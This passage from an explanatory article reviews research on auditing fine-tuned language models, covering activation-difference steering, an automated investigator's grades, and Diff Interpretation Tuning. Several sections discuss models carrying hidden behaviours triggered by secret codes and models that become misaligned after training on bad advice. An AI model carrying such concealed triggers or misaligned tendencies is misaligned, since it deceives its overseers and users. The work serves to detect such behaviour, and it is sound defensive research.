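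They also tested how the vector changes a model's answers by adding $\alpha\bar\delta_j$ to the fine-tuned model's activations at every token while it answered 20 ordinary requests. They made $\alpha$ as large as possible without making the text incoherent. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, a model trained on risky financial advice replied with a pitch for high-growth stocks. Answers produced this way were generally much closer in meaning to the fine-tuning data than the model's usual answers.

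Researchers who already know the subject of the training data may read too much into such clues, so Minder, Slocum and colleagues gave the job to an automated investigator based on GPT-5. Its task was to work out what 33 fine-tuned models had learned:

- 20 models had learned false facts from invented documents, for example about baking cakes;
- 6 had learned from bad medical, financial or sports advice;
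- 6 played a game in which they gave hints about a secret word;
- 1 was the cat-loving model.

The investigator could also send a limited number of prompts to both the original and the fine-tuned model. For comparison, another investigator saw the models' ordinary answers to the same 20 requests but no activation differences. A separate model graded each conclusion from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 required only the broad topic or something similar, while higher grades required details.

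| Investigator | Prompts allowed | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| With activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Without them | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The activation differences were clearly useful, since an investigator given them and no prompts reached better conclusions than one given only 50 prompts. The paper's claim that its investigator was over 30 times better at identifying details is less informative, because it compares a rate of 30% with one close to zero. Even with the activation differences, the investigator usually missed many details.

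The method is also better at recovering the subject of the training data than at finding behaviour that the data do not reveal. A vector that points to stocks and high returns shows that a model learned from financial advice, but not that it has become misaligned in other conversations. The investigator reliably noticed bad training data or odd behaviour from the differences alone in three of the six models trained on bad advice. The cat-loving model is the encouraging exception, because its trace revealed a preference that was not visible in the data.

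### Overfitting and mixed data

Minder, Slocum and colleagues suspect that the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training document is about baking, a model can lower its loss by shifting its activations towards baking for any text. To test this, they replaced the part of each activation that lies along $\bar\delta_j$ with the same part from the model before fine-tuning. This made Qwen, Llama and Gemma models worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents. It made the Qwen and Llama models better at predicting ordinary web text, as expected if the shift was due to overfitting. The Gemma result was unclear, because replacing activations along unrelated directions also harmed that model.

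They then added ordinary web text to 40,000 documents containing false facts. Adding just 4,000 web texts weakened the traces considerably. When the data were half false-fact documents and half web text, the investigator's average grade was no higher than 2 in any setting. In Llama 3.2 1B, however, the added text also made the model learn the false facts less well, which may partly explain its weaker traces.

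### Training a model to describe its own changes

Activation differences give an investigator clues that it still has to interpret. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, tried to have the fine-tuned model describe the change in plain language. Their method, Diff Interpretation Tuning, works as follows:

1. Take one model and fine-tune thousands of copies of it, each on a different subject.
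2. Label each copy with a correct description of what it learned.
3. Train a single LoRA adapter so that any of the copies gives its own description when the adapter is attached.
4. Attach the adapter to a new copy and ask the same question.

If $M_i$ is a fine-tuned copy, $y_i$ its description, $q$ the question and $A$ the adapter, the loss is

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_{M_i \oplus A}(y_i \mid q),$$

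where $\oplus$ means attaching the adapter. This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, except that the model underneath the adapter changes from one item to the next. The question stays the same, so the adapter can lower its loss only by using the differences between the models.

In one test, each copy had a hidden favourite topic, such as basketball, which it brought up only if the prompt began with a particular code. The researchers trained the adapter on 4,660 copies and tested it on 100 others by asking what topic they had learned, without giving the code. In the other test, each copy had learned from 100 invented news stories about one event, and the adapter had to supply a headline that never appeared in the stories. An automated judge scored the answers from 1 to 5. The table gives average scores, including those from using one test's adapter on the other test.

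| Adapter | Qwen3-4B: topics | Qwen3-4B: news | Gemma3-4B: topics | Gemma3-4B: news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on topics | 4.76 | 1.25 | 4.82 | 1.08 |
| Trained on news | 1.22 | 4.22 | 1.16 | 4.56 |
| None | 1.21 | 1.00 | 1.12 | 1.00 |

The result on hidden topics is impressive, because a simpler method scored only 1.38. In that method, the Qwen model answered 20 ordinary questions without the code, and another model guessed the topic from its answers. The adapter also did almost as well when the trigger was an invisible character that did not appear in its training data. The news test is less demanding because the event is not hidden. The fine-tuned model will write a story about it on request, and another model can summarise that story. The adapter still scored higher than this method, partly because the stories contain extra details that can end up in the summary.

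The adapter was almost useless outside the task it was trained for. The news adapter did no better on topics than a model with no adapter. The answer format probably wasn't the cause, because the researchers had another model convert the answers into the right form. Goel and colleagues blame the small and uniform set of training models, and think a larger, more varied set might help.

Goel and colleagues also trained an adapter to report the secret code instead of the topic. It failed on all 100 test copies of each of five models. Random guessing would succeed about once in 1,000 attempts. The researchers speculate that finding the input that triggers a behaviour may be much harder than describing the behaviour. This matters for models like those of Dubiński and colleagues, which look safe until a prompt contains the right cue. An adapter might reveal that such a model has a hidden behaviour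 without identifying the cue that triggers it.

### Why instruction tuning is a harder case

Minder, Slocum and colleagues also applied their method to chat tuning and found little or no trace of it. They conclude that readable traces seem specific to narrow fine-tuning, and warn that narrowly tuned models may be poor stand-ins for models with ordinary post-training. The signal from narrow fine-tuning was strong enough to stand out even when they compared a base model with a chat model that had later learned false facts, a comparison that also included all the changes from chat tuning.

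The subtraction itself suggests why. The change in an activation can be written as a constant part and a part that depends on the text:

$$\delta(x) = c + g(x).$$

Averaging over unrelated texts recovers $c$ and removes most of $g(x)$. Training on narrow data favours a large $c$, because the same shift helps with every item. In a collection of instructions on many subjects, a constant shift towards baking would help with recipes but hurt translation and arithmetic. Training on such a collection therefore favours changes that depend on the prompt, which averaging mostly removes.

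Diff Interpretation Tuning has a related problem. A word or a headline can sum up a narrow fine-tune, so it is easy to write a correct description and grade the adapter's description against it. Instruction tuning changes many behaviours at once, and nobody knows the full correct description. Goel and colleagues say that fine-tuned models outside the laboratory are often more complex like this, and they present their two tests only as a proof of concept.

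Wang and colleagues are also cautious about their success, because they already knew which behaviour to look for, an automated grader could easily detect it, and the fine-tuning was brief. They expect longer and broader training might require other tools, such as crosscoders.

A change in few-shot learning would be especially hard to find with the activation-difference method, because the method uses the first five tokens of a web page, which rarely contain a complete example. If fine-tuning had made a model less likely to follow flipped labels, the change might appear only after several labelled examples. Researchers would have to measure the difference where the model produces its answer.
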